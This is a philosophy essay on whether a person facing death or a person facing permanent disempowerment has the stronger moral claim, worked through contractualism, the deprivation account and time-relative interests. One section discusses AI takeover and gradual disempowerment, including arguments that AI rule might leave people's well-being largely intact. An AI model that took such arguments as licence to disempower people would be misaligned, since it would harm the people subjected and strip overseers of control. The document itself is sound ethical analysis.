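# Permanent disempowerment compared with death: how serious is each person's claim?

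## What a personal claim is and what counts as permanent disempowerment

Death and lifelong subjugation are both grave harms to the person who suffers them, and some moral theories depend on how they compare. A utilitarian settles conflicts between people by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Other philosophers compare what each individual has at stake, one person against another, so they cannot reach a verdict without knowing which harm is more serious. The comparison now also matters in writing on artificial intelligence (AI), where some fear that AI systems will kill everybody and others fear that they will take control and leave people alive. The same question arises when the rulers are human and there is only one victim.

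Suppose a brutal regime holds two strangers, Maria and Thomas, both 30 and healthy. The regime will execute Maria tomorrow. It will keep Thomas alive into old age, but officials will decide where he lives, what work he does and whom he may see, and no one will be able to free him later. A rescuer has time to save only one of them. She has never met either, and neither did anything to cause their situation. Many people would probably lean towards saving Maria. That leaning is weaker if Thomas will also be beaten and go hungry, and stronger if his captors will treat him kindly.

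### Claims and pairwise comparison

A claim here is a person's moral reason to be protected from a harm, based on what would happen to that person. Some philosophers call this a "complaint". Claims are central to contractualism, the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reproduces his formula, which says that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. The grounds for rejecting a principle must be personal, so an individual can object only to what the principle would mean for her, not to what it would mean for others.

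Suppose that a principle would place a burden on one person, and that every alternative would place a heavier burden on somebody else. The person with the lighter burden cannot reasonably reject the principle, because someone else has a more serious objection to each alternative. Philosophers call this procedure pairwise comparison, and it compares people's burdens one against one without adding them up. In an example of Scanlon's that Politika summarises, Jones is suffering very painful electric shocks, and the only way to end them is to interrupt a broadcast to millions of people for about fifteen minutes. A utilitarian who sums the viewers' enjoyment may have to let the shocks continue. Pairwise comparison sets each viewer against Jones in turn, and no viewer would lose nearly as much from the interruption as Jones would suffer from the shocks.

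The harm to Jones is obviously worse than the harm to a viewer, but it is harder to rank the harms to Maria and Thomas, and the ranking can matter a great deal. Work by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who criticised Scanlon on this point, suggests an awkward case in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for one day less. Strict pairwise comparison favours the one person, because each of the million has slightly less to complain of. By the same reasoning, if Maria's claim is even slightly stronger than Thomas's, the rescuer should save one person in Maria's position before a million in his. If Thomas's claim is slightly stronger, she should free one captive and let a million people die.

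Scanlon himself has given up the strict version. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls it a mistake to weigh a person's objection against only the strongest single objection on the other side. He instead starts with swimmers stranded on two rocks by a rising tide. One swimmer on each rock has an equivalent reason to want rescue, and these two reasons counterbalance each other. If one rock holds another swimmer, nothing offsets that swimmer's reason, so the rescuer must go to the larger group. Scanlon notes that the argument would fail if the people on one rock had stronger reasons, perhaps because they were much younger. (This is why Maria and Thomas are the same age.) For unlike harms, such as death and paraplegia, someone has to specify how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of how to do this. Philosophers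 also dispute whether contractualists can make numbers count in something like his way. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, judged an earlier attempt of Scanlon's a failure and offered a different justification.

So letting numbers count in part makes the comparison of death with subjugation more pressing, if anything. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle position that shows the same thing. He begins with two common judgments, that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before we save one from death, and that we ought to save one person from death before any number from a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, lets claims add up only when they are serious enough to be relevant to the strongest claim against them. Lifelong confinement looks at least as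 serious as being bedridden for life, so on this view enough confined people could outweigh one dying person. It is much harder to say whether losing all political power is serious enough.

Public opinion does not provide a ready-made scale for comparing these claims. In *How Do People Balance Death Against Lesser Burdens?*, Voorhoeve and Luptakova (2021) presented dilemmas about priorities to a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom. Half of them did not always prioritize the more severe harm, and an overwhelming majority held views that departed from the standard principles for allocating health resources. The dilemmas tested those health principles, and people might answer differently about captivity.

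The strength of a claim also depends on more than the size of the loss. *Should losses count?* (Voorhoeve 2006) critically examines the Complaint Model, a reading of Scanlon on which a person's complaint grows as her level of well-being falls and as she loses more compared with what she could have had. Scanlon adds that the strength of a reason is a different sort of fact from hours of pain or years of life, so getting from one to the other always takes a judgment. And some objections do not concern well-being. A principle that hands out burdens by race may reduce its victim's welfare no more than a lottery would, but she has an additional objection to it because it fails to respect her status as a person. A subjugated person may have objections of that sort, which a dying person may or may not share.

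### Whose claim is stronger, and which fate to prefer

Which fate a person should prefer for herself is a separate question from whose claim is stronger when two people face different fates, and an answer to one does not always carry over to the other. Even if any sensible captive would rather live as Thomas will than die as Maria will, it does not follow that Thomas has the weaker claim.

Scanlon illustrates the gap with a case about organs. A principle lets people keep their organs even when someone else would gain more years of life from them. A person who thinks only of her own prospects may ask whether to give up that protection in return for a right to demand an organ if she ever needs one. Suppose she has sufficient reason to accept the bargain. She might also have had sufficient reason to refuse it, since security in one's own body is worth a great deal too. Imposing the bargain on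 everyone would then deprive others of an option they could reasonably have preferred, which counts against imposing it. But Scanlon thinks that if the bargain is not good enough for a person who considers only herself, she has no sufficient reason to force it on others.

People may well have the same latitude in choosing between death and subjugation. One prisoner would accept lifelong bondage for the chance of hearing news of her children, another would rather die, and it is hard to show that either is mistaken. If both choices are reasonable, the rescuer cannot learn from either how Maria's claim compares with Thomas's. She needs to judge how serious each fate is for the person who undergoes it, and what people would choose for themselves is only some evidence of this. A person's own preference matters more directly when a rescuer can do nothing except change one prisoner's death sentence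 to bondage for life. No second person's claim is then involved, and the obvious thing to do, if there is time, is to ask the prisoner.

### Four cases and a numerical example

A person is permanently disempowered if they survive but lose effective control over the main conditions of their life for as long as they live. Control is effective when a person can actually use it, so a vote in elections that change nothing does not count. The main conditions include bodily safety, home, work and companionship, and the laws and institutions on which these depend. The loss can come with great cruelty or with none, so a single judgment about "disempowerment" would cover very different lives. The four cases below show this range.

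| Case | What life is like | Value of each year | Value of 50 years (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh bondage | Forced labour, violence and want at a master's command | −0.2 | −10 |
| Lifelong confinement | Bearable treatment, but no life outside the place of detention | 0.2 | 10 |
| Political subjection | Private life goes on without any share in public power | 0.6 | 30 |
| Comfortable guardianship | A ruler whom no one can remove meets the person's needs | 0.9 | 45 |

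The figures are for a standard example, a person aged 30 with 50 years left, for whom each year in freedom would be worth 1. F is the value of the future she would have had in freedom, which is 50, and D is the value of her future when disempowered, which is given in the last column. A year worth 0 is neither good nor bad for her on balance, so a year of harsh bondage, which has a negative value, is one she would be better off without. We need an account of why death is bad for a person to turn these totals into losses and compare them with the loss from death. The most common is the deprivation account, on which death is bad because, and to the extent that, it takes away good life.

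The numbers are illustrative and not based on measurement, and they depend on a view of what makes a life good. A score of 0.9 for comfortable guardianship assumes that a person can lose the final say over her life and keep nearly everything that makes it good for her. Anyone who thinks self-government is central to a good life will want a much lower score. The example also holds the value of each year constant, although a captive may adapt or break down over the decades. The table measures only well-being, so it omits any wrong that domination (being subject to another's power to interfere at will) may do to a person whose life goes well.

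A personal claim counts only what the individual herself loses. A swimmer stranded on the rocks with four others cannot object on her own behalf that the other four will drown, because their deaths do not happen to her. Likewise, the end of the human species, or its permanent loss of power, does not strengthen the claim of each person who lives through it, except where it changes that person's own life, for example by taking her family or making her work pointless. A lone prisoner and a member of a conquered species can therefore have equally strong claims, even though there is more to regret in the conquest.

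### AI takeover and gradual disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can no longer obtain food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These forms can occur separately. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Humanity has then lost nearly all of its influence over the large course of events, but each person may run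 their own life much as before, so the loss that counts towards anyone's personal claim may be very small.

Harsh bondage and lifelong confinement both involve incapacitation. For an individual, political subjection is closer to disenfranchisement. Comfortable guardianship can combine disenfranchisement with domination by a ruler who never uses force.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. Bales points out that AI systems would have a motive to hold power over people only if they were strong enough to overpower humans but could still profit from human labour or had something to fear from human resistance. Even then, trade might serve them better than force. Far more capable systems would have little reason to control people, though they could still ruin human lives by taking the resources that people need. Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment speculative and guesses that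 AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

People might also lose control without anyone seizing power. Bales mentions but sets aside a world with so many AI systems that humans struggle to understand it or shape what happens. Such scenarios are now called gradual disempowerment. In them, firms and governments gradually replace workers and officials with AI, come to depend less on human labour and cooperation, and so have less reason to serve human interests. This need not involve violence at any stage, and an individual could end up in political subjection, under comfortable guardianship, or in a much worse position than either.

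The terms used to discuss AI risk can obscure the comparison between Maria and Thomas. On one definition, humanity is permanently disempowered whenever it can never again determine its own future, which includes extinction. This definition is convenient for estimating total risk, but it groups a world where everyone is dead with one where people are alive and well fed but cannot determine their future. Bales separates the two and studies only disempowerment. The forum post *Levels of Doom* also separates extinction from disempowerment, and both from "eutopia", a future in which humans have the resources and freedom to develop as they choose. It traces some confused disagreements to the word "doom", which can refer to extinction or to disempowerment. The post also makes an observation relevant to the moral question: many people already feel disempowered and feel all right, so they see little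 difference between disempowerment and a good future.

### Above, beside or below

Thomas's claim can be stronger than Maria's, equal to it or weaker. If it is stronger, the rescuer should free him and leave Maria to die, and if it is weaker, the rescuer should save Maria. The answer may differ from case to case. Someone could consistently hold that a person facing harsh bondage has a stronger claim than a person facing death, and that a person facing comfortable guardianship has a weaker one.

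"Beside" can mean that the claims are equal or that they are on a par, meaning comparable but neither stronger, weaker nor exactly equal. We can distinguish the two cases by slightly strengthening one side. Suppose the rescuer learns that Maria, once free, would live a month longer than anyone had thought, so she has slightly more to lose. If the claims were equal before, hers is now stronger and the rescuer should save her. If they were on a par, the extra month need not make her claim the stronger one, and the rescuer may still choose either.

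Whether claims are equal or on a par also matters when more people are in danger. Equal claims counterbalance each other, so if two people are in Maria's position and one is in Thomas's, Scanlon's argument about the rocks implies that the rescuer should help the two. Claims on a par are not equivalent, and it is unclear whether they counterbalance, so adding a second person might leave the choice just as open. Scanlon's theory allows this result. He writes that contractualism needs only a partial ordering of reasons, which consists of yes-or-no answers about whether a given reason is sufficient to reject a principle, given the opposing reasons. This is not an argument for parity, since an ordering can also have gaps because some things cannot be compared.

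## How much each fate takes away: the deprivation account

Whether Thomas's claim is stronger than, equal to or weaker than Maria's depends first on how much each would lose. Thomas's loss is easier to picture because he will live through it, whereas Maria will no longer have a life that can go badly once the regime has executed her. Nagel (1970) concluded in *Death* that if death is bad for the person who dies, it can only be because of what it takes from her.

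Nagel argues from ordinary attitudes. Bach had more of the good of life than Schubert because he lived longer, but nobody thinks Shakespeare has suffered more from death than Proust because he has been dead longer. Most people also wouldn't think it a great misfortune to be frozen for a few centuries and then revived, as long as they lost no conscious life. So people seem to object to losing life, not to time spent out of existence. Nagel also holds that biological survival alone has no value. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma that ends in death twenty years later. On this view, a regime that kept Thomas permanently unconscious would take as much from him as one that executed him.

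Timmerman (2021), in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, makes the idea more exact with a principle from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Under this principle, an event's value for a person is the value of her life as it actually goes, minus the value it would have had in the most similar possible world without the event. In Timmerman's example, a 30-year-old who dies in a car crash with 60 happy years ahead of her loses 600 units of well-being, while a 105-year-old with two good years left loses 20.

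The principle covers every kind of event, so it applies to disempowerment as well. Let P be the value of a person's life up to now. If she stays free, her whole life is worth P + F. If she dies, it is worth P, and if she lives on disempowered, it is worth P + D. Subtracting gives the two losses:

- Death costs (P + F) − P = F.
- Disempowerment costs (P + F) − (P + D) = F − D.

Death takes away F, the value of the person's free future. Disempowerment takes away F − D, where D is the value of the disempowered life that remains, so it is worse than death exactly when D is below zero. In the standard example, death is a loss of 50, harsh bondage 60, lifelong confinement 40, political subjection 20 and comfortable guardianship 5, so only harsh bondage is worse than death. The two losses always differ by D, however good the free future would have been. Which fate is worse therefore depends on whether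 the captive's remaining life is worth having, which is partly a question of evidence about real captives.

By the same arithmetic, death takes less from people who are already captive. If a guard kills a woman who had no prospect of release, she loses 10, because she would otherwise have stayed captive for life. A free woman of the same age would lose 50. Few people would accept that the captive's claim against being killed is only a fifth as strong.

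### Which free future counts

F is the value of a life the person never leads, so we must choose which life to count. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (Hanser 2005) discusses this problem as it arises for Jeff McMahan (*The Ethics of Killing*). In McMahan's example, a young man with acute leukaemia dies of a haemorrhage. Without the haemorrhage he would soon have died of another complication, but without the leukaemia he would have lived for many more years. His death took very little from him on the first comparison and a great deal on the second. McMahan grants that different comparisons may suit different purposes here, although he thinks most deaths have a single correct one.

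In a harder case, a man is murdered a few hours before a group of hit men would have killed him. If we imagine only that the murder had not happened, he lost one afternoon. McMahan accepts this result. He argues that if we also remove the hit men, we must remove the bus that would have hit the man a week later, and there is no good place to stop. Hanser finds it hard to believe that the presence of other killers makes the murder harmless. Timmerman answers that the murderer's and the hit men's plans together deprived the victim of a long life, even if neither did so alone.

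A rescuer can avoid part of this dispute because she is choosing between futures she can bring about. If a second officer has orders to shoot Maria in the afternoon, and the rescuer can stop only the morning's execution, Maria gains only a few hours. If the rescuer can get her out of the country, Maria gains 50 years. The same applies to Thomas, whose release is worth little if a neighbouring regime will seize him next week.

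The choice of comparison matters even more if freedom might bring an extremely long life. The table shows how the loss from comfortable guardianship, at 0.9 a year, changes with the length of either future.

| Future in freedom | Future under guardianship | Cost of death | Cost of disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50 years | 50 | 5 |
| 500 years | 50 years | 500 | 455 |
| 500 years | 500 years | 500 | 50 |
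| 50 years | 500 years | 50 | −400 (a gain) |

In the second row, death is still worse by 45, as in the first row, but the ward's loss has risen from a tenth of the dying person's loss to about nine tenths. That would not alter a strict one-against-one verdict, but if serious claims add up in proportion to what people lose, two wards would now outweigh one death, where before it took more than ten. Most of the ward's loss in this row comes from missing 450 years of life, so it resembles an early death more than subjection. If the ruler extends her life as well, as in the third row, her loss is again a tenth of the loss from death.

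In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be in the interest of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 per cent a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). On these assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

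This supports 500-year futures only conditionally, because the 1,400-year figure depends on an assumption about what superintelligent medicine could do. No existing treatment has shown that such long lives are possible. Bostrom also calculates the tolerable risk for a gain of just 20 years, in case ageing itself proves hard to treat, and it falls to about 33 per cent.

Long futures may also be worth less than their length suggests. Bostrom considers people who care less about later years simply because they are later, and his models often discount each further year by 3 per cent. At that rate, the ward's loss in the second row of the table falls from 91 per cent of the loss from death to about 30 per cent, because the centuries she misses count for very little. He also considers people for whom each added year matters less when they already have many. With the figure he takes from health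 economics for this effect, and no discounting, the ward's loss is about 83 per cent of the loss from death. On what he calls the "full cup" stance, years beyond about seventy add little to anyone's life, which would bring a 30-year-old's F back to around 40. He rejects this stance and suspects that it appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

Even if lives of 1,400 years are possible, a victim of an AI takeover may not have lost one. In one world without the takeover, AI systems serve people well and cure ageing. In another, nobody ever builds such systems and she lives an ordinary 40 or 50 more years. How much she lost depends on which world we compare with the takeover, and choosing between them is like choosing between no haemorrhage and no leukaemia. A case of Timmerman's also suggests some caution about remote benefits. Betty is dying of a heart defect, and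 an enemy who wants to make her death worse signs a binding agreement to give her a fortune if she recovers. Bradley's principle implies that the scheme works, since Betty now loses a billionaire's life. Timmerman denies that the agreement gives her any more to lament, because living to collect the money was never a relevant possibility for her.

Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence, one that does not share human aims, might not kill everyone, so people could perhaps tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. His argument would then depend heavily on how the survivors lived, but his basic life-expectancy calculation does not count separately the people who survive without control over their lives.

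### What makes a captive's year good or bad

D depends on a theory of well-being, and the leading theories treat the four cases differently. *Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) describes several of these theories as accounts of how well a whole life goes. According to hedonism, a life is as good as its pleasures minus its pains. A year of comfortable guardianship may then score a full 1, or more if the ruler keeps people happier than they would keep themselves. A year of lifelong confinement could score below 0 if the prisoner were miserable most days, or well above 0.2 if the prisoner grew content.

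On desire-based theories, the answer depends on what the captive wants. Someone who never cared about politics loses little of what she wants under political subjection, but the same regime may frustrate a committed campaigner's strongest desire every day. If well-being is the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, a prisoner can raise D by ceasing to want what she cannot have. Bramble describes another version, less easily affected by such resignation, that compares two lives by which one a person would prefer as her actual life after experiencing both from the inside. A resigned prisoner might still prefer the free life by a wide margin.

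Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Self-government is plausibly one of them. Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, argues that people are agents who live by their own goals, and that their lives have meaning and value if they can pursue these goals in line with their own ideas of the good. Suppose that self-government makes up half the value of a free year. Comfortable guardianship might then score 0.4 instead of 0.9, which gives a D of 20 and a loss of 30. This loss is six times as large as before but still smaller than the loss from death. Removing a good can lower the value of a year towards zero. The value falls below zero only if the year also contains something bad, such as pain, terror or degradation, or if the lack of self-government is itself bad enough to outweigh every good she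 still has.

Nagel's best-known example shows why a person's contentment does not settle how much he has lost. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all the desires he has left. He does not mind his condition, but most people would regard it as a terrible misfortune for him, and Nagel says it is almost as severe as death. A hedonist who counts only pleasure and pain would have to say that the man may have lost very little. The comparison with guardianship is imperfect, because an ordinary ward can still think, read, love and resent her ruler, so she keeps much of what the injured man has lost. But if a ruler deliberately kept people childish to keep them content, their condition would be closer to his.

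Another of Nagel's claims supports staying alive. He holds that if we set aside everything good and everything bad in a person's experience, what remains is "emphatically positive", so life can be worth living even when the bad parts outweigh the good ones. Suppose the scores in the standard example leave this out, and experience itself adds 0.3 a year. A year of harsh bondage is then worth 0.1 and a free year 1.3. The loss from bondage is still 60, because the extra value appears in both futures and cancels, but the loss from death is now 65. If Nagel is right, fewer captives have a negative D than a list of their sufferings would suggest. Timmerman doubts that continued life must contain any good.

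Some people expect that humans could lose power to AI systems without any loss of well-being. In online debate about gradual disempowerment, they compare humanity with the aristocracy, which lost influence as industry grew. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse than before, because the economy was growing and other people could gain without taking from them. Supporters of this view say that people could likewise own land and investments, trade with far more capable AI systems under laws that protected everyone, and live much as retired people do today.

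Like Bales's scenario of a galaxy run by AI systems, the analogy shows that a group can have a small share of power while its members live well, but it does less to show that F − D is small. The deprivation account compares an aristocrat's life with the life he would have had if his class had kept its privileges, and he may have been worse off by that measure even if he lived better than his grandfather. More importantly, an aristocrat who lost his privileges often kept his property, his access to the courts and the freedom to take up a profession, so he still controlled the main conditions of his life. Critics of the analogy ask what people could offer in trade when machines do almost everything better, and what would make vastly stronger systems obey the law. Retired people, by contrast, depend on a state that other human beings run, staff and vote for. The argument is plausible where people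 lose relative power but keep secure rights. It is less plausible where they hold their property only for as long as a ruler allows it, even if they are rich.

### Epicurus's objection

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus would have rejected the figure of 50 for Maria's death. Burri quotes his advice to become "accustomed to the belief that death is nothing to us". On his view, a dead person feels nothing and so suffers nothing bad. There also seems to be no time at which death could harm Maria, since it hasn't happened while she is alive and she no longer exists once it has.

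If Epicurus is right, death takes nothing away from a person, while disempowerment still takes away F − D. Every disempowerment that makes a person's life worse would be a greater harm than death. The rescuer would have to save someone from a comfortable guardianship that takes away 5 before she saved Maria's life. That is very hard to accept, though an Epicurean could reply that it only shows how firmly people hold the mistaken belief that death harms the person who dies.

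Nagel denies that a person must feel an evil for it to be bad for her. If a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, he has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. We normally think that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, but the Epicurean has to say that betrayal is bad because discovering it makes people unhappy. Nagel would identify the subject of a misfortune by her history and possibilities, not just by her state at a given moment. Maria existed and had a future, so we can say who lost it even if we cannot say when she lost it.

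Bradley replies differently. He argues that a dead person has a well-being level of zero, so Maria is worse off at each later time when she would have been living well. Bramble objects that someone for whom nothing is good or bad has no well-being level at all, just as a radio turned all the way down makes no sound, rather than a sound of zero volume. He prefers to say that death makes a person's life worse as a whole without making her worse off at any time.

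That solution could have made it impossible to compare Maria's harm with Thomas's. If captivity is bad because it makes Thomas worse off on particular days, and death is bad because it makes Maria's whole life worse, the two harms seem to need different measures. Bramble judges all harms by their effect on lifetime well-being, including those that also make a person worse off from day to day. The subtraction with P, F and D does the same. Some will not want to accept one implication of Bramble's view, that an extra mild headache is not bad at all if it makes no difference to a person's life as a whole. Lifelong subjugation, however, clearly does make such a difference.

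An Epicurean may still think that a merely comparative loss is a poor sort of harm. Burri repeats an example from Kai Draper in her 2024 review of *Almost Over*, a book on ageing and dying by the American philosopher Frances Kamm. A spa has two excellent massage therapists, one of whom is slightly better. Booking the other is bad for a customer in the deprivationist's sense, but it is hardly a tragedy. The example does show that a comparative loss gives someone a self-interested reason to choose differently, and a rescuer deciding which loss to prevent needs reasons of that kind. If an Epicurean grants that Maria has good reason to want her 50 years, refusing to call her death "bad" makes little difference to her claim.

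### When everything is over

Some philosophers accept that death deprives people of good life but think this is only part of why it is bad. Nagel himself suspected that this account leaves out something about "the future prospect of permanent nothingness". In a footnote, he discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people grow from spores that have existed for ages, and hatching a spore early would give a person thousands of extra years. Being born late would then deprive someone of life, as dying early does, yet Nagel thinks people would feel differently about it.

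Hanser sketches a rival account on which death is the loss of the basic powers that make up being alive. A person who goes blind loses something important even if her life turns out better as a result, and someone who dies loses the powers on which all her others depend. How serious a harm is depends mainly on the kind of good lost, so it makes little difference to the harm of dying whether the person's future would have been bright or dull. Hanser does not discuss subjugation, but on his account Maria's claim seems more serious in most cases, because she loses her basic powers, while Thomas keeps his and loses much of the opportunity to use them. Harsh bondage is a less clear case, because Hanser leaves open whether these powers are still goods when the life they support has permanently lost its value.

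Kamm's (1993) case of Limbo Man, in *Morality, Mortality*, separates the end of existence from the loss of good years. Limbo Man has a fixed quantity of good life left, and he would rather go into a coma and have it later than have it now, because this puts off the time when everything is over for him. Waiting gives him no extra good life, so if his preference is reasonable, the deprivation account is incomplete. David Benatar goes further and holds that death is bad in large part because it annihilates the person, who has an interest in continuing to exist as well as in the good things that existence would bring.

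Let A be how bad an early death is apart from the good life it takes away. The harm of death is then F + A and the harm of disempowerment is still F − D, so disempowerment is worse only when D is below −A. If A is 10, the harm of Maria's death is 60, the same as the harm of harsh bondage. In the other three cases, the gap between death and disempowerment grows by 10. The value of 10 is only an illustration, since Benatar does not specify how bad annihilation is.

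Thomas will die too, at 80, whereas Maria dies at 30. If annihilation is equally bad whenever it comes, A counts equally against both fates and cancels out, so disempowerment is again worse whenever D is below zero. A can affect the ranking only if it is worse to stop existing sooner than later. Benatar believes that it is, other things being equal, and Limbo Man's preference suggests the same.

Other factors said to make death worse also apply partly to captivity. Kamm's "insult factors" include that death takes away something a person already had and causes a decline, and enslavement does both. Burri argues that death is bad for people as agents because it thwarts their agency, which subjugation also does, though less completely. A should therefore include only the part that is unique to an early death.

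Timmerman argues that A is zero. His example is Diego, who is dying of cancer and has nothing good ahead of him. Diego can die painlessly now, or he can suffer for a time and then exist for ever at a well-being level of exactly zero. If the suffering is slightly less bad than annihilation, Benatar's view implies that Diego should choose to suffer, which Timmerman finds absurd. He adds that if delaying annihilation by a week were worth a millisecond of intense pain, Diego could keep accepting that trade for ever and suffer an infinite amount for an existence with nothing good in it.

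The second argument depends on the value of each further week staying roughly constant. If it shrank fast enough, the total pain worth suffering would have a limit, but Timmerman calls this ad hoc, and he thinks even a small amount of pain would be too much. Limbo Man gives A only limited support because he gives up nothing by delaying. His preference would make sense if postponing death merely broke ties between otherwise equally good futures, and a tie-breaker is far too weak to offset 50 years of harsh bondage. Christopher Belshaw, in the review that Berfrois excerpts as *Willhavehadism, Alloverism, Insultism*, sees no reason to prefer the postponed year, even as a tie-breaker, if it is exactly like the one Limbo Man could have now.

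Timmerman thinks the best defence of Benatar is that some amounts of suffering are on a par with annihilation while larger amounts are clearly worse. A would then have no single value. If any value from 5 to 15 were defensible, a captive whose D is −20 would be worse off than someone who dies, and one whose D is −2 would be better off. Harsh bondage, at −10, would fall in between, and a slightly kinder master would not settle whether it is better or worse than death. Timmerman objects that any such limits are arbitrary.

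## How age and psychological change affect the comparison: time-relative interests

Maria and Thomas are both 30, so comparing them did not raise the question of age. Suppose Maria were a newborn with 80 years ahead of her. On the deprivation account, her death would be a loss of 80, compared with 50 for a 30-year-old. Many people doubt that a newborn loses so much more by dying than a young adult does. If they are right, how bad death is depends on something besides the amount of good life lost, and that other factor may not affect subjugation in the same way.

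McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, argues that the missing factor is a person's psychological connection to her later self. A newborn has a long future but almost no mental ties to the person who would live it. McMahan therefore measures harms by time-relative interests, meaning a person's stake, at a given time, in a later good or harm. This stake is weaker when her psychological ties to her later self are weak.

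### Why a person's own future can matter less to her

McMahan argues that identity is not the basis of a person's self-interested concern about the future, contrary to what people usually assume. He uses a case of Parfit's called Division. One of three identical triplets has a dying body and a healthy brain, while his brothers have healthy bodies but have lost their cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon transplants one of his hemispheres into each brother. People can survive with a single hemisphere, so he would have survived if the surgeon had transplanted only one. After both transplants there are two people, and he cannot be both. Yet this seems more like surviving twice than like dying, and before the operation he would have had reason to fear the torture of either man. Identity cannot be the basis of this fear, because he is identical with neither.

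McMahan bases self-concern on the relations that normally accompany identity. Some are direct psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief or character trait. Overlapping chains of these connections can also link a woman of 80 to herself at 20, even if she remembers nothing from that age. The same brain must also keep its capacity for consciousness, and he thinks this alone supports some concern. If someone were going to erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while you stayed awake, and then torture your body, it would still make sense to fear the torture. He doubts that brain continuity alone gives anyone much reason to care about distant benefits.

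Identity is all or nothing, but these relations come in degrees. Dossena (2024), in *O dano da morte*, sets out the resulting formula from McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*. The value of a future event is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which represents how strongly the person now is related to herself at the time of the event. For a whole future, we do this for each year and add the results. If v is the value of a year and c the strength of the connection to it, the interest is:

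c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

If every c is 1, the total is simply F. Connections normally weaken with time, so suppose that a 30-year-old's connection to her next 50 years averages 0.7. Her interest in living is then 35. A newborn with 80 years ahead and an average connection of 0.05 has an interest of only 4. (Nobody has a way of measuring c, so these values are as illustrative as those for a year of captivity.)

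The case for the discount rests mostly on judgments about early death. Replying to the philosopher John Broome in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan points out that without a discount, death is a greater misfortune for a 28-week-old fetus than for a teenager. He also criticises the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that measures the harm done by illness and early death, for assuming that from birth onwards, the loss grows with the number of years lost. That assumption implies that we should save some number of very premature infants before a larger number of ten-year-olds.

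Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, adds evidence from public spending. The United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with about 2.5 million other deaths, but it spends very little on research to prevent miscarriage. If people thought these were the worst of all deaths, they would presumably spend more. Bradley suggests that people might think the harm to a fetus is immense but matters less because a fetus has a lower moral status. Millum replies that people do not seem to think the harm is that great in the first place.

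### How the ranking reverses

The 30-year-old loses 0.4 a year to political subjection, or 20 over her remaining life. With an average connection of 0.7, her interest in avoiding subjection is 14, compared with 35 for avoiding death. Multiplying by 0.7 reduces both figures by the same proportion, so death is still two and a half times as serious.

The discount can change an adult's ranking only if captivity gets better or worse over time. Suppose a prisoner faces 20 harsh years, each worth −0.5, and then 30 bearable years, each worth 0.5. The total is 5, so on the deprivation account she should prefer this future to death. Now suppose she is fully connected psychologically to her future self for the first 20 years and half connected for the other 30, which still gives an average of 0.7. The harsh years then count for −10 and the bearable ones for only 7.5, so her present interest in living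 on is slightly negative, at −2.5.

The ranking also changes for a newborn. Her present interest in avoiding a lifetime of political subjection is only 1.6 (80 × 0.4 × 0.05). But at 20 she will have 60 years left, and if her average connection to those years is 0.7, her interest in not spending them in subjection will be 16.8 (60 × 0.4 × 0.7).

| Person | Interest in avoiding death | Interest in avoiding lifelong political subjection |
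|---|---|---|
| Adult of 30 | 35 | 14 |
| Newborn | 4 | 1.6 now, 16.8 at the age of 20 |

Death is more serious than subjection for the adult but less serious for the newborn. Even comfortable guardianship is slightly more serious than death for the newborn, because it would frustrate an interest of 4.2 at age 20.

An example from *The Ethics of Killing*, which Dossena repeats, shows why the later interest counts. Without therapy, a fetus will suffer severe pain in middle age that no drug can relieve. The fetus now has almost no interest in avoiding that pain, but the adult will have a strong interest in avoiding it, which withholding the therapy frustrates. Killing the fetus would prevent the adult's interests from arising. Subjection from birth resembles withholding the therapy, because the person survives and will later have reason to object.

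Millum reaches the same kind of result in a case about medicine. A disease kills some newborns and permanently blinds others. One drug cures both groups, but the hospital does not have enough for everyone. Millum supposes that each newborn has 80 years of life at stake, that blindness halves the value of each year, and that a newborn's loss of future life counts for a quarter of its full value. Preventing a death is then worth 80 × 0.25, or 20, while preventing blindness is worth 80 × 0.5, or 40. Millum accepts that treating the blindness does twice as much good, even though he thinks dying is worse for a person than being blind. He adds that the dying infants are worse off overall, which may be a reason to put them first.

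The advice is harder to accept when the harm is subjection rather than blindness, because a rescuer would leave one baby to be killed so that another could grow up with a vote. The problem concerns only the very young, though. Millum thinks a typical five-year-old already has most of the capacities that make a future matter to a person, including lasting memories, friendships and an understanding of past and future. In the example, death becomes the more serious harm again once a child's average connection to her future passes about 0.2.

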